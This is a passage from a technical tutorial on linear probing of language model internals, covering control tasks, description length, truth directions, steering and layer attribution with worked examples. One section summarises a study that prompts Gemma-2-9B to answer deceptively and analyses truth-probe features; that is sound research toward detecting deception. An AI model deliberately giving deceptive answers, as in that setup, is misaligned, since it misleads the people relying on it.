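Replacing the linear probe with an MLP adds 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one, so the larger probe's main advantage is its ability to memorise. Reducing the MLP to ten hidden units barely lowers accuracy on the real task and makes the probe much more selective. Penalising large weights and training on fewer examples could also help. Dropout, which randomly sets entries to zero during training, was the most popular way of restraining probes, but it did not help. The large MLP's selectivity fell to 4.1 when dropout was used.

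Ranking layers by selectivity can also reverse their ranking by accuracy. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes a word's identity easier to read, which helps with both the real task and the control task.

Pimentel and colleagues, who had argued that researchers should use the best-performing probe available, rejected the question behind the test, calling the choice between "the state encodes the structure" and "the probe learned the task" a false dichotomy. Information about a label is in the state whenever some function can extract the label from it, and learning the task means finding such a function. They also pointed out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table with no learned parameters. Selecting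 for high selectivity therefore favours probes that are bad at memorising, although much knowledge of a language, such as the meanings of its words, is memorised. Control tasks also remove ambiguity, since "love" has to be a noun everywhere or a verb everywhere.

This objection is decisive if the aim is to measure mutual information. It is weaker against claims about linear decodability, because those claims concern the form of the information, and a flexible probe can hide differences in form. Pimentel and colleagues accept ease of extraction as a legitimate goal and urge researchers to define it more rigorously.

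Hewitt and Liang intended the control task to measure the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) later found that control accuracy dropped substantially when an untrained model replaced the trained one, so it also depends on the states. This makes sense because a probe has to identify a word before it can output the word's tag.

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argued that selectivity measured in cross-entropy has errors very similar to those of the gain over a control function, so the two criteria should favour similar probes. The experiments support this only weakly. The rank correlation between selectivity in accuracy and gain in cross-entropy was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. The correlations between the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of a single criterion were similar, ranging from 0.06 to 0.18. Switching from accuracy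 to cross-entropy evidently changes the ranking of probes a great deal, whichever control one uses.

Li and Subramani applied control tasks to 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1. Linear probes recovered a word's inflection, such as its tense or number, with roughly 90–100% accuracy in every layer. Selectivity in most languages was between 0.4 and 0.6, meaning that accuracy was 40 to 60 percentage points higher than on the control task. The probes also recovered the dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") with 80–100% accuracy in the first layers, but with selectivity close to zero. The dictionary form may still be linearly decodable, because finding it is largely a matter of looking up one word at a time, which is almost the same kind of task as the control. Selectivity is informative only when the property follows a rule that goes beyond the identity of the word.

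### Charging the probe for its complexity

Voita and Titov proposed a way to keep using powerful probes while accounting for the effort they need. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the states make the labels easy to predict, she can send a short message. The length of the shortest message is the description length of the labels given the states.

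In their online code, Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, at log₂ K bits each for K possible labels. Alice and Bob then train identical probes on those examples. Alice uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, which takes as many bits as the probe's total cross-entropy on it. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat with the next block, roughly doubling the amount of data each time. The fewer examples a probe needs to predict well, the shorter the message, because all later blocks take fewer bits. Their variational code directly counts the information in the probe's weights as part of the message length. The two codes gave similar results.

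An MLP probe on ELMo's first layer reached 97.5% accuracy on part of speech and 91.9% on the control task, which uses random tags. The variational code took 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones, or about 0.09 and 0.5 bits per word, compared with 5.5 bits per word without compression. The difference between learning a rule and memorising tags is far clearer in the code lengths than in the accuracies.

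At the embedding layer, accuracy even put the two tasks in the wrong order, with 93.7% on the real task and 96.3% on the control. The real tags still had the shorter code, at 163 kilobits against 267. Voita and Titov repeated this comparison with ten different probe settings. Accuracy gave the wrong order in eight of them, while description length never did. The trained and untrained versions of ELMo differed by 2.1 points in part-of-speech accuracy, but the untrained model's code was about 30% longer.

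This is a reasonable compromise. A researcher can use a large probe, as Pimentel and colleagues wanted, but the code gets longer if the probe memorises, which was Hewitt and Liang's concern. The code length still depends on the family of probes and the amount of data, so it can be used to compare layers or models under the same conditions but has little meaning as an absolute number. An MLP can also have a short code, so a claim about linear decodability still requires a linear probe.

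### Giving the probe the shape of a component

Description length measures how hard information is for the probe to extract, which may differ from how hard it is for a component of the model to extract. In *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) proposed that a probe should have exactly the same architecture as the component being studied. The family V then consists of the functions that this component could compute with some choice of weights. The output layer is a linear map followed by a conversion to probabilities, so the principle gives a linear probe for it, but it gives a different kind of probe for an attention head.

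A head decides how strongly to connect two positions i and j by multiplying one state by a matrix K and the other by a matrix Q, and taking the dot product of the results:

αᵢⱼ = (Khᵢ) · (Qhⱼ).

It then converts these scores into positive weights that sum to one. Each score is linear in either state when the other is fixed but depends on their product, so no linear probe of a single state can match it. The team built a probe with this form and trained K and Q to recover syntax trees, which link each word to the word it depends on. The probe calculates a tree's probability by multiplying the weights on its links, then dividing by the sum of these products over all possible trees.

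An English sentence contains an estimated 31.2 bits of information about its syntax tree on average. A probe shaped like an attention head extracted up to 28.0 bits, or 90%, from BERT's states. It extracted 82% from RoBERTa and 89% from ALBERT, two related models. A restricted version with equal key and query matrices, similar to earlier probes for syntax, recovered only 23 bits. The probe did not do as well on an untrained model with BERT's architecture, so training had put syntax into a form that an attention head could read. The 31.2-bit estimate comes from a deep network, and if it is too low, the percentages are too high.

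The researchers then replaced the probe's attention weights with those of BERT's own unmodified heads. None of the heads produced weights that strongly resembled syntax trees. A head with the right K and Q matrices could extract nearly the whole tree, but BERT's heads do not have those matrices. Several heads might still extract the tree together, each following a few kinds of grammatical link, and the paper leaves open whether BERT uses the information at all. An architecture-matched probe therefore measures how much information a component could use, which is an upper limit on how much it does use. The same is true of a linear probe and the neurons that might read the property it predicts.

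### Success through correlated features

A probe may reach high accuracy by using something other than the property named in its labels. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that, even under favourable conditions, a probe can use correlated features when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy.

Their proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest training example. When a linear boundary separates the classes, logistic regression without a penalty on its weights approaches the same solution as training continues.

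Suppose a state has one coordinate for a person's gender and one for profession. The gender coordinate is +1 or −1. In the training data, the profession coordinate is always +0.5 when gender is +1 and −0.5 when gender is −1. The gender coordinate alone separates the two groups perfectly, with a margin of 1. Weights of (1, 0.5) give a larger margin, √(1 + 0.25) ≈ 1.12, so a probe trained to maximise the margin uses both coordinates. For a new person with a gender coordinate of +1 and a profession coordinate of −3, the score is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the probe predicts the wrong gender.

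The proof requires the correlation to hold only among the training examples nearest the dividing line. An ordinary test set is unlikely to reveal the problem, because it comes from the same source as the training data and usually contains the same correlation. To detect it, a researcher has to test the probe on examples in which the two features vary independently or their correlation is reversed.

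A probe can also decode a property that was never useful to the model. Belinkov describes experiments by Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, who trained models on data in which a linguistic property had the same value in every example. The property so could not help with the task, but probes could still learn to predict it from the models' states.

### XORs of unrelated features

Sam Marks found a more surprising case in LLaMA-2-13B while testing a claim about XORs that had seemed implausible. Marks took true and false statements about the locations of cities, along with their negations, put "Alice:" or "Bob:" in front of each, and recorded the residual stream after layer 14 at the final full stop. Linear probes could detect the name and the negation, as expected. They could also predict the XOR of the two (whether exactly one of "the name is Alice" and "the statement contains *not*" was true),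 which the model has no obvious reason to compute. Their accuracy was almost perfect, well above the 75% that a linear probe can reach when two features are linearly decodable and their XOR is not.

If such XORs are common, probes should generalise badly. Let a and b be two features with values +1 and −1. Their product ab is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ, so it encodes their XOR. Suppose the state is (a, ab) and b is +1 throughout the training data. The two coordinates are then identical, and the probe gives them equal weight. When b becomes −1 in new data, the score is a − a = 0, and the probe does no better than chance. This failure doesn't require a and b to be correlated, only that b be constant in the training data.

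Marks's probes did better than this argument predicts. Probes trained to detect true statements after "Alice:" worked well after "Bob:", although transfer from plain to negated statements was worse. The probes may have done better because the original features are larger in the state than their XOR. For example, if the state is (3a, ab), training on the same data gives weights in the ratio 3 to 1. The score is then 9a + ab, which equals 10a in the training data and 8a when b changes, so the probe still classifies every example correctly. In LLaMA-2-13B, the states did vary less along the XOR's direction than along the directions of the original features.

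There are several possible explanations. XORs might appear by chance, because a large network applies many nonlinear functions to its inputs. Marks tested this by shuffling the model's weights and concluded that chance alone was not enough. The XORs might instead be a by-product of learned computation. If the model tracks many features that correlate slightly with combinations of a and b, a probe can add up these weak signals. Interference would have a similar effect, for instance if an attention head wrote a slightly different vector for a whenever b was also present. Finally, the model might compute many combinations early because later layers may use some of them.

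The AND-computing toy network of *Compressed Computation*, a later paper, shows how the by-product could arise. Only a few of its inputs were active at a time, and each neuron's weights took one of two values, typically about 0.1 and −0.25. For any two inputs v₁ and v₂, the neurons therefore fall into four groups: both weights positive (A), only the first positive (B₁), only the second positive (B₂), and both negative (C). With an offset of 0.05 and no other active inputs, they produce:

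| v₁, v₂ | A | B₁ | B₂ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The combination 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) equals 1 only in the last row, so it computes AND. The same neurons also give

XOR = (20/3)(B₁ + B₂ − 2C),

which is 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the four rows. Training rewarded only ANDs, and no single neuron computes XOR. Other active inputs add noise, which the readout reduces by averaging over the many neurons in each group.

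This makes the by-product explanation more plausible, since the XOR in the toy network is a side effect of a computation the network needs. But nobody has shown that LLaMA-2-13B's XORs arise in this way. Whichever explanation is right, a probe's training data should vary in as many respects as possible, including ones that seem irrelevant to the label.

### How much of the state a property accounts for

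A linear probe can decode a property with high accuracy even when the property makes up very little of the state. In the earlier variant of the running example, the state after layer 1 was (n + 0.001y, n). A linear probe with weights 1,000 and −1,000 recovers y perfectly, although y accounts for one two-millionth of the state's variance.

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, measure this share by running the probe in reverse. Their encoding probe takes a set of known features, such as word identity and grammatical category, and uses ridge regression to predict the state. The measure of failure is the unexplained variance:

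unexplained variance = (squared error of the prediction) / (total variance of the state) = 1 − R².

They fit the probe with all the features, remove one group, fit it again and record how much the unexplained variance rises. The rise is that group's contribution beyond what the other groups explain. In the running example, y and n together predict (y+n, n) exactly. The coordinates have variances of 2 and 1, for a total of 3. Removing y leaves a variance of 1 unexplained and removing n leaves 2, so y contributes one third of the total and n two thirds.

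The researchers applied both kinds of probe to wav2vec2, a transformer that processes recorded speech. From its best layer for each task, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%. These accuracies do not show which matters more in the states, because the tasks differ in labels and difficulty. The encoding probe measures both on one scale, the variance left unexplained. Removing the phonetic features raised this variance more than removing the speaker's identity did.

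The contrast was sharper in a version of wav2vec2 fine-tuned to recognise speakers. In its upper layers, an ordinary probe could still identify speech sounds with above-baseline accuracy. But removing phonetic features barely affected the reconstruction, while removing speaker identity left almost all of the variance unexplained.

For BERT, Shen and colleagues compared syntactic features with fastText vectors, which stand for the words themselves. The words contributed more, but removing the syntactic features also raised the unexplained variance. They conclude that the syntax in BERT's states is not just a side effect of word identity. The method controls only for the correlated features that the researcher lists, and only as well as the list describes them. A fastText vector captures a word imperfectly, so some of the contribution credited to syntax may still come from the words. The measured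 contribution of each group of features also depends on the group's size and richness.

Shen and colleagues point out that the encoding probe remains observational. Even if a variable accounts for a large share of the variance, that does not prove the model uses it. In the running example, if reader B is the only reader, y still accounts for a third of the state's variance but has no effect on the output.

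## Why the probe's direction need not be the model's direction

A linear probe's weight vector is a direction in the residual stream. Researchers often call it the model's "truth direction" or "plural direction". Some take its largest entries as the places where the model stores the property, and others add it to the state to change what the model does. Both uses assume that the model writes a property along the direction that is best for reading it. The running example, whose state is (y+n, n), is a counterexample. Layer 2 writes (y, 0), which lies along (1, 0), while the best probe has weights (1, −1).

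### Filters and patterns

Neuroimaging researchers encountered this problem when they trained linear classifiers on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explain in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that a classifier's weights suit a computer interface for a paralysed patient, which needs the most accurate possible reading of the patient's mental state. But the weights can mislead a surgeon who needs to know which tissue produces a signal before deciding where to cut, because a large weight may fall on a channel unrelated to the signal.

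Their first example has the same form as the running example. One channel records the signal plus a disturbance, such as the heartbeat, and a second records the disturbance alone. The best classifier again gives both channels weights of equal size. In another example, the uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one.

Haufe and colleagues call the weights that extract a signal a *filter*. The *pattern* describes how the signal enters the data, meaning how much each coordinate changes when the signal grows by one unit. One can be derived from the other. Let ŝ = w·h be the probe's score, with h measured from its average, and split the state into a part proportional to the score and a remainder uncorrelated with it:

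h = aŝ + ε.

Now take the covariance of both sides with ŝ. On the left, since ŝ is itself w·h, this gives Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the states. On the right, ε drops out and a·Var(ŝ) remains. So the pattern is

a = Σw / Var(ŝ),

or, up to scale, the data covariance times the filter. In the running example, the first coordinate has variance 2, the second has variance 1, and their covariance is 1:

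Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]], w = (1, −1), Σw = (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0).

The score has variance 1, so the pattern is (1, 0), the direction in which layer 2 writes. The remainder ε is (n, n), which is layer 1's update. The probe's second weight cancels n and does not indicate where y is.

The pattern Σw can be computed without building the full covariance matrix, because each of its entries is the covariance between one coordinate and the probe's score. The filter w and the pattern point the same way if the coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Language models are far from this case. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the variance of the Llama-3.3-70B states it studies is concentrated in fewer than 100 effective dimensions out of 8,192.

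The conversion can't correct a probe that learned the wrong feature. If the probe tracks sentence length instead of truth, the converted pattern describes how the state varies with sentence length.

### Adding a direction to the state

Steering means adding a vector to the state while the model runs. Suppose y is −1 and a researcher wants the model to behave as if it were +1. The probe's score has to rise from −1 to +1. Adding the probe's own direction (1, −1) achieves this, and so does adding the pattern at twice its length, (2, 0). The readers respond very differently:

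| Vector added | Resulting state | Reader A outputs +1 | Reader B's output changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (n − 1, n) | 15.9% | – |
| Probe direction (1, −1) | (n, n − 1) | 50.0% | 34.1% |
| Pattern (2, 0) | (n + 1, n) | 84.1% | 0% |

Adding (2, 0) produces the state that the model would have computed from the same n with y = +1, so every reader responds as it would to a real change in y. Adding (1, −1) also moves the second coordinate. Reader A makes only half the shift it should, and Reader B, which does not read y, changes its output whenever n lies between 0 and 1.

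If reader B is the only reader, nothing in the model depends on y. But steering with the probe's weights will still change the output about a third of the time, so a researcher may wrongly conclude that the model uses y. Steering with the pattern correctly leaves the output unchanged.

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, constructed the same kind of false alarm for a common image-classification test, which multiplies the model's gradient by an estimated concept direction to measure how sensitive the output is to the concept. In their toy case, the model's weights are (1, −1) and the concept moves the data along (1, 1), so the concept cannot affect the output. Using the pattern as the estimated direction gave a sensitivity of zero, but using the classifier's weights gave a sensitivity that depended on the angle of an unrelated source of variation.

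Pahde and colleagues also trained image networks on data with artificial concepts, such as a timestamp added to photographs of skin lesions. Comparing activations with and without the concept gave them its true direction. In VGG16, patterns lay closer to that direction than classifier weights did at every layer they tested, but classifier weights better separated images with the concept from images without it. They then fine-tuned the network to ignore the timestamp, using each kind of direction. The share of the network's decision that an attribution method traced to the timestamp fell from 62% to 26% with the pattern, but only to between 54% and 60% with classifier weights. Two other networks barely changed with either kind of direction. They still recommend classifier weights for detecting concepts.

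### Logistic regression and the difference of class means

The easiest way to estimate a pattern is to take the average state of examples with the property and subtract the average state of examples without it. For a probe trained by least squares on two classes, this difference is proportional to Σw. In the running example, the averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference is (2, 0).

Logistic regression generally finds another direction. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, prove that if the states in both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance matrix Σ_W, then with unlimited data

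w ∝ Σ_W⁻¹ (μ₊ − μ₋),

where μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means. The inverse covariance turns the weights away from directions in which examples of the same class differ a lot. That improves classification, but it also turns the vector away from the direction in which the property itself moves the state.

Within each class of the running example, only n varies, and it varies equally in both coordinates. Σ_W is therefore [[1, 1], [1, 1]], which has no inverse. Adding λ to its diagonal makes it invertible and gives the ridge regression weights from earlier, proportional to (1+λ, −1). As λ grows, the weight vector turns from the best filter, (1, −1), towards the pattern, (1, 0). A penalty on large weights can thus make a probe less accurate but a better steering vector. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) reports a related result, that probes without such a penalty tend to find directions that fail when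 researchers intervene on them.

The covariance also matters when one compares two probes. A small angle between weight vectors is common evidence that two probes found the same thing, and a large angle that they didn't. After layer 1 of the running example, the state is (n, n). Probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular there, yet they give identical scores. Ying and colleagues instead use a cosine weighted by the data covariance,

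w₁·Σw₂ / √((w₁·Σw₁)(w₂·Σw₂)),

which is the correlation between the two probes' scores. They trained truth probes on several kinds of statements, including logical, fictional and ethical ones, and tested each on the others. The weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well the probes transferred, against 56% for the ordinary cosine.

The difference of class means also has a weakness, because it includes everything that differs between the classes. Suppose that, in the training data, n averages +0.5 when y is +1 and −0.5 when y is −1. The class means are then (1.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −0.5), and their difference is (3, 1). Adding that vector would move reader B. The probe (1, −1) would still recover y perfectly. Balancing the data so that other properties don't vary with the label is therefore even more important for estimating a pattern than for training this probe.

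### Truth directions in LLaMA-2

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) pointed out that labelled examples give researchers two obvious directions for steering a model, the probe's weight vector and the vector joining the class means. Marks and Tegmark compared the two for truth. They trained probes on simple statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and intervened on statements about a different subject, the meanings of Spanish words. They showed the model two of these Spanish-word statements labelled TRUE or FALSE and asked it to label a third. They added the truth vector to the states at the end of the third statement if it was false, and subtracted it if it was true.

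They scaled each vector so that, by the probe's score, adding it turned the average false statement into the average true one. They then measured how far the model's preference for TRUE over FALSE moved towards its usual preference for statements of the opposite kind. A value of 0 means no movement and 1 means the full distance. On this scale, the running example's reader A scores 0.5 for the probe direction and 1 for the pattern. The table gives the results for making false statements look true, followed by those for making true statements look false:

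| Training data | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, class means | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, class means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.77 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.99 | 0.58 / 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33 / 0.52 | 0.85 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 1.00 | 0.81 / 0.95 |
| "x is larger than y" | 0.28 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.67 / 1.01 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.08 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.46 | 0.68 / 0.27 |

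The probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well, so their accuracy did not reveal the gap in the 13B model. In the 70B model, the gap was mostly gone, and logistic regression sometimes did slightly better.

The last row shows that a vector can steer a model's answers about truth without representing truth in general. Its training text contained no labelled facts, only passages ending in a likely or an unlikely word. Probes trained on this text did worse than chance on some sets of true and false statements, but the difference of class means still steered the 13B model well. Marks and Tegmark suggest this may be because likely statements in the Spanish data also tend to be true (the correlation is 0.95).

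The scaling also somewhat favours the difference of means. Scaling the logistic regression vector to match the probe's score makes it the projection of the mean difference onto the probe's direction, which is never longer than the mean difference itself, so some of the gap may come from a smaller push. In the running example, lengthening the probe's vector to match the length of (2, 0) raises reader A's rate of +1 from 50% to 66%, still below 84%, and reader B's output now changes 42% of the time. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that one fixed steering strength had effects of very different sizes across probes.

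### Tests on other models

Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *MURANO*, repeated the class-means intervention on LLaMA-2-13B, training on cities with negations, and obtained 0.88 and 0.98, close to the original 0.85 and 0.97. They did not repeat the logistic regression intervention, so their results confirm only the class-means side of the comparison. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used a different edit, reflecting each state across the plane perpendicular to the probe's direction. The difference of means again had the strongest effect on the output.

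Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran the most careful comparison, on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They tested the directions given by 13 values of λ in (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), plus the difference of means, μ₊ − μ₋. They compared all directions at steering strengths that produced the same side effect, measured as the change in the model's next-token probabilities on neutral sentences.

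For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best probes had a λ close to the average variance per dimension within a class. They ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference of means. Steering worked best with λ between 10 and 316 times the average variance, which puts the direction much nearer the difference of means. In a sweep over ten layers, the best steering direction lay at least as far towards the difference of means as the best probe did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

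For truthfulness, steering along the direction near the best probe moved the model's preference for the true answer only 21–64% as much as steering along the difference of means. Geometry explains most of this gap. Across both concepts, the cosine between directions near the best probe and the difference of means was 0.25–0.46, and the limit on side effects allowed a push along the former only 1.3–1.5 times as strong as along the latter. The cosine multiplied by the relative strength of the push predicted where steering would work best in all six combinations of model and concept.

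The difference of means is not always the best steering vector, however. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well, and directions between the two steered 27–56% better, but most of that advantage disappeared when the probe and the steering experiment used the same texts. Using the same texts also made the direction near the best probe steer truthfulness in Gemma 1.3 times as strongly as the difference of means, mainly because the effect of the difference of means fell by two thirds. Sadeghi and Becker computed their directions from a formula instead of training probes, and they measured shifts in preference, which need not change the model's answer.

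Ying and colleagues found that a direction that decodes truth across many subjects may still work poorly for steering. Adding directions specific to one kind of truth raised the model's confidence in correct answers, while adding a general truth direction lowered it slightly. They suggest that the model may not use the general direction to produce true answers. Since these directions come from probe weights, the weak result could also occur because the weights are tilted away from the pattern.

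### Splitting a truth probe into features

A probe's direction can also be a mixture, with some parts that affect the output and others that don't. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tried to separate them using a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to approximate each state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each direction dᵢ is a feature, and fᵢ is how active it is in a given state. Substituting the sum into a probe's score gives w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ), so w·dᵢ measures how closely feature i aligns with the probe.

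The researchers told Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true, and studied the state after layer 20. They excluded logistic regression because its weights were too unstable. Its training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% at every penalty they tried, but only about 4 of its 30 most heavily weighted features were the same with no penalty as with the strongest. They instead used an existing truth probe, which regresses the states on the labels. In Haufe and colleagues' terms, this probe's direction is already a pattern, so the tilt of logistic regression is not the cause of the results that follow.

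They ranked the dictionary's 16,384 features by alignment with the probe, and again by how strongly small changes in each feature affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features on the two lists had 12 in common, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. But most of the features best aligned with the probe were not among those that affected the preference most.

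Next they removed features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ from the state, and counted how often the answer flipped. Removing 16 features from both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Equally large sets of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and random features flipped 1%. The model kept answering "True" or "False" throughout. A further comparison, averaged over five runs, removed 16 features at a time:

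| Features removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activity together | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Highest by output sensitivity | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1%, so the direction affects the output. But alignment alone is a poor guide to which features carry that effect, partly because w·dᵢ leaves out how active a feature is, and partly because a feature can align with the probe without carrying the property. In the running example, if the probe is the pattern (1, 0) and the dictionary is the two heads' directions, (1, 0) and (1, 1), both directions have a product of 1 with the probe, although the second carries only n.

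The small overlap between the lists is weaker evidence than the removals, because the sensitivity ranking poorly predicted which removals would flip answers. Removing the features also pushed the model towards "False" without making it more honest. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%.

*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) found a similar mismatch on other tasks. The estimated effect of steering along a selected feature was only a few per cent as large as a probe's coefficient implied, and the two could differ in sign.

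Tiwari and colleagues studied one model, one layer, one dictionary and one main task, so their percentages may not carry over elsewhere. The gap also narrowed when they ranked features on half the statements and removed them on the other half. Removing features on both lists then flipped 12.2% of answers. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe still flipped 8.5%, against 1.0% for random features.

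## Finding which layer wrote the information

To find out where a model computes something, researchers often train a separate linear probe on the state after each layer and plot the accuracies. *Addition in Four Movements* (Yan, 2025) applied this method to LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, using the state at the last token of an addition problem. The probes for the sum were trained to distinguish neighbouring values, such as 500 to 509. Their accuracy stayed near chance up to layer 8, rose sharply around layer 16 and was close to 100% from layer 19. Probes for carries also came close to 100% by layer 19, while probes for the separate digits of the sum levelled off only after about layer 28. Yan interprets these curves as stages of processing, with the core arithmetic in the middle layers and a more abstract form of the result in later layers.

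The curves alone can't establish this order. Sums from 500 to 509 differ only in their last digit, so the sum probe and the last-digit probe both decode the last digit, the first on a narrow range of problems and the second on a wide range. This difference in range may explain part of the gap between layer 19 and layer 28.

### What a rise in accuracy can mean

A probe may succeed at a layer because the embedding held the property, because an earlier layer wrote it and nothing has removed it, or because attention copied it from another position. Accuracy can also rise because a layer removed something that interfered with the probe. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) argues that the usual sweep across layers confuses where a model stores a concept with where a probe recovers it best.

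A probe of the embedding layer tests whether the current token alone is enough to predict the information. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-4B to predict how many tokens of its answer remained. The error was far higher at the embedding than in later layers, so the current token alone is not enough to predict the count. Most of the improvement came in the middle third of the network. The paper describes this location as dependent on the setup, partly because an earlier study found layers 8 to 15 most informative.

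An untrained copy of the model provides a second baseline, and comparing against it can change which layer scores highest. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained small transformers to find one digit of a number N written in base B. The digit is the coefficient of Bᴰ, so for N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1 the answer is 15. The obvious method is to divide N by Bᴰ, round down and take the remainder modulo B. At the position of the token for D, linear probes predicted the quotient best after layer 2, with an R² of 0.96, but probes on a model with random weights could already predict much of it. Training closed the largest share of the gap between the untrained model's R² and a perfect score at layer 6, where it closed 33%.

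Even within one layer, a probe's score depends on where the vector is taken from. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, trained more than 144,000 linear probes on the outputs of individual modules in vision and language models. Choosing the best combination of layer and module improved accuracy much more than choosing the best layer of the residual stream. In language models, the normalised input to the MLP about 60% of the way up worked well. Normalisation writes nothing to the stream, so a high score there indicates how readable the information is but doesn't identify the component that wrote it.

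### Splitting a probe's score among components

Any linear score of the state splits into one term per component, just as the output layer's token scores do. For a fixed direction w,

w·hₖ = w·h₀ + (w·a₁ + w·m₁) + … + (w·aₖ + w·mₖ).

Each term is one component's contribution. The direction can be a probe's weights, to find where the probe's score comes from, or the output layer's weights for a particular token, in which case the method is called direct logit attribution. If the score uses a normalised state, the researcher computes the scaling factor once, from the whole state, and applies it to every term, so the terms still add up exactly.

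*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) applied this to 12-layer models the size of GPT-2 Small. The last few MLPs supplied nearly all of the predicted token's score, and the final MLP alone supplied about a third. Attention and the embedding contributed almost nothing to it. Attention still mattered, because without it an MLP has no information about the preceding words. The method assigns the score to whichever component put the information into the form that w reads, and none of it to the components that the information came from.

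The terms can also be positive or negative, and they cancel heavily. A second paper by Oskin, *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), counted individual MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads as components. At the median, the contributions against the predicted token added up to twenty times the net score. It took 53 components to reach 90% of the net score, but 23,971 to reach 90% of the sum of the contributions' absolute values. The number of components said to produce a score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how they were counted.

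Some methods trace a probe's score further back. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) replaces each MLP with a transcoder, a network that approximates the MLP's output as a sum of a few learned features. It then follows the score through these features to the earlier features and paths that made the concept detectable. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) trains a probe directly on the contributions of individual attention heads, so the probe's decision splits into one score per head.

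A layer gets credit for a property such as y in the running example according to how much its contribution to the reader's score changes with y. In the state (y+n, n), reader A uses the direction (1, 0). Layer 1 contributes n to its score and layer 2 contributes y. Changing y from −1 to +1 raises layer 2's average contribution by 2 and leaves layer 1's unchanged, so layer 2 gets all the credit.

If we add a third layer whose MLP reads the second coordinate and writes (−n, 0), the state becomes (y, n). Two neurons are enough, because −n = ReLU(−n) − ReLU(n). Reader A's accuracy rises from 84.1% to 100%, even though the new layer's contribution, −n, has the same average for both values of y. Averages add up across components, but accuracy also depends on how much the score varies within each class, and layer 3 removes that variation.

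### Training probes on updates

Another approach is to train the probe on a layer's update instead of on the state. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) did this for abstract patterns. A sequence such as "cat dog dog cat" follows the rule ABBA, and so does "oil pig pig oil". Each prompt contained two complete examples of one of six rules, followed by the first three words of a third example. The researchers trained a linear probe to identify the rule from each layer's update at the last position, then tested it on sequences that shared no words with the training sequences.

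In Qwen3-8B, the probes did best on updates from the middle layers, where a control probe for the last visible word did worse. Testing the probes on new words is a good safeguard, since a probe that had only learned which words go with which rule would fail. But success on new words doesn't show that the middle layers computed the rule at that position. The model could have computed it while processing the two complete examples, and an attention head could then have copied the result.

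Zhang and colleagues argue that using the update removes much of the information that the stream held before the layer. Subtracting the earlier state does remove that vector from the sum. But the layer computed its update from the earlier state, so the update can contain the same information again. The running example shows how a probe on the update can mislead in both directions. Each row below gives a different third layer:

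| Layer 3 writes | Resulting state | Probe on the update | Probe on the resulting state | Reader A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (y+n, n) | – | 100% | 84.1% |
| (−n, 0) | (y, n) | 50% | 100% | 100% |
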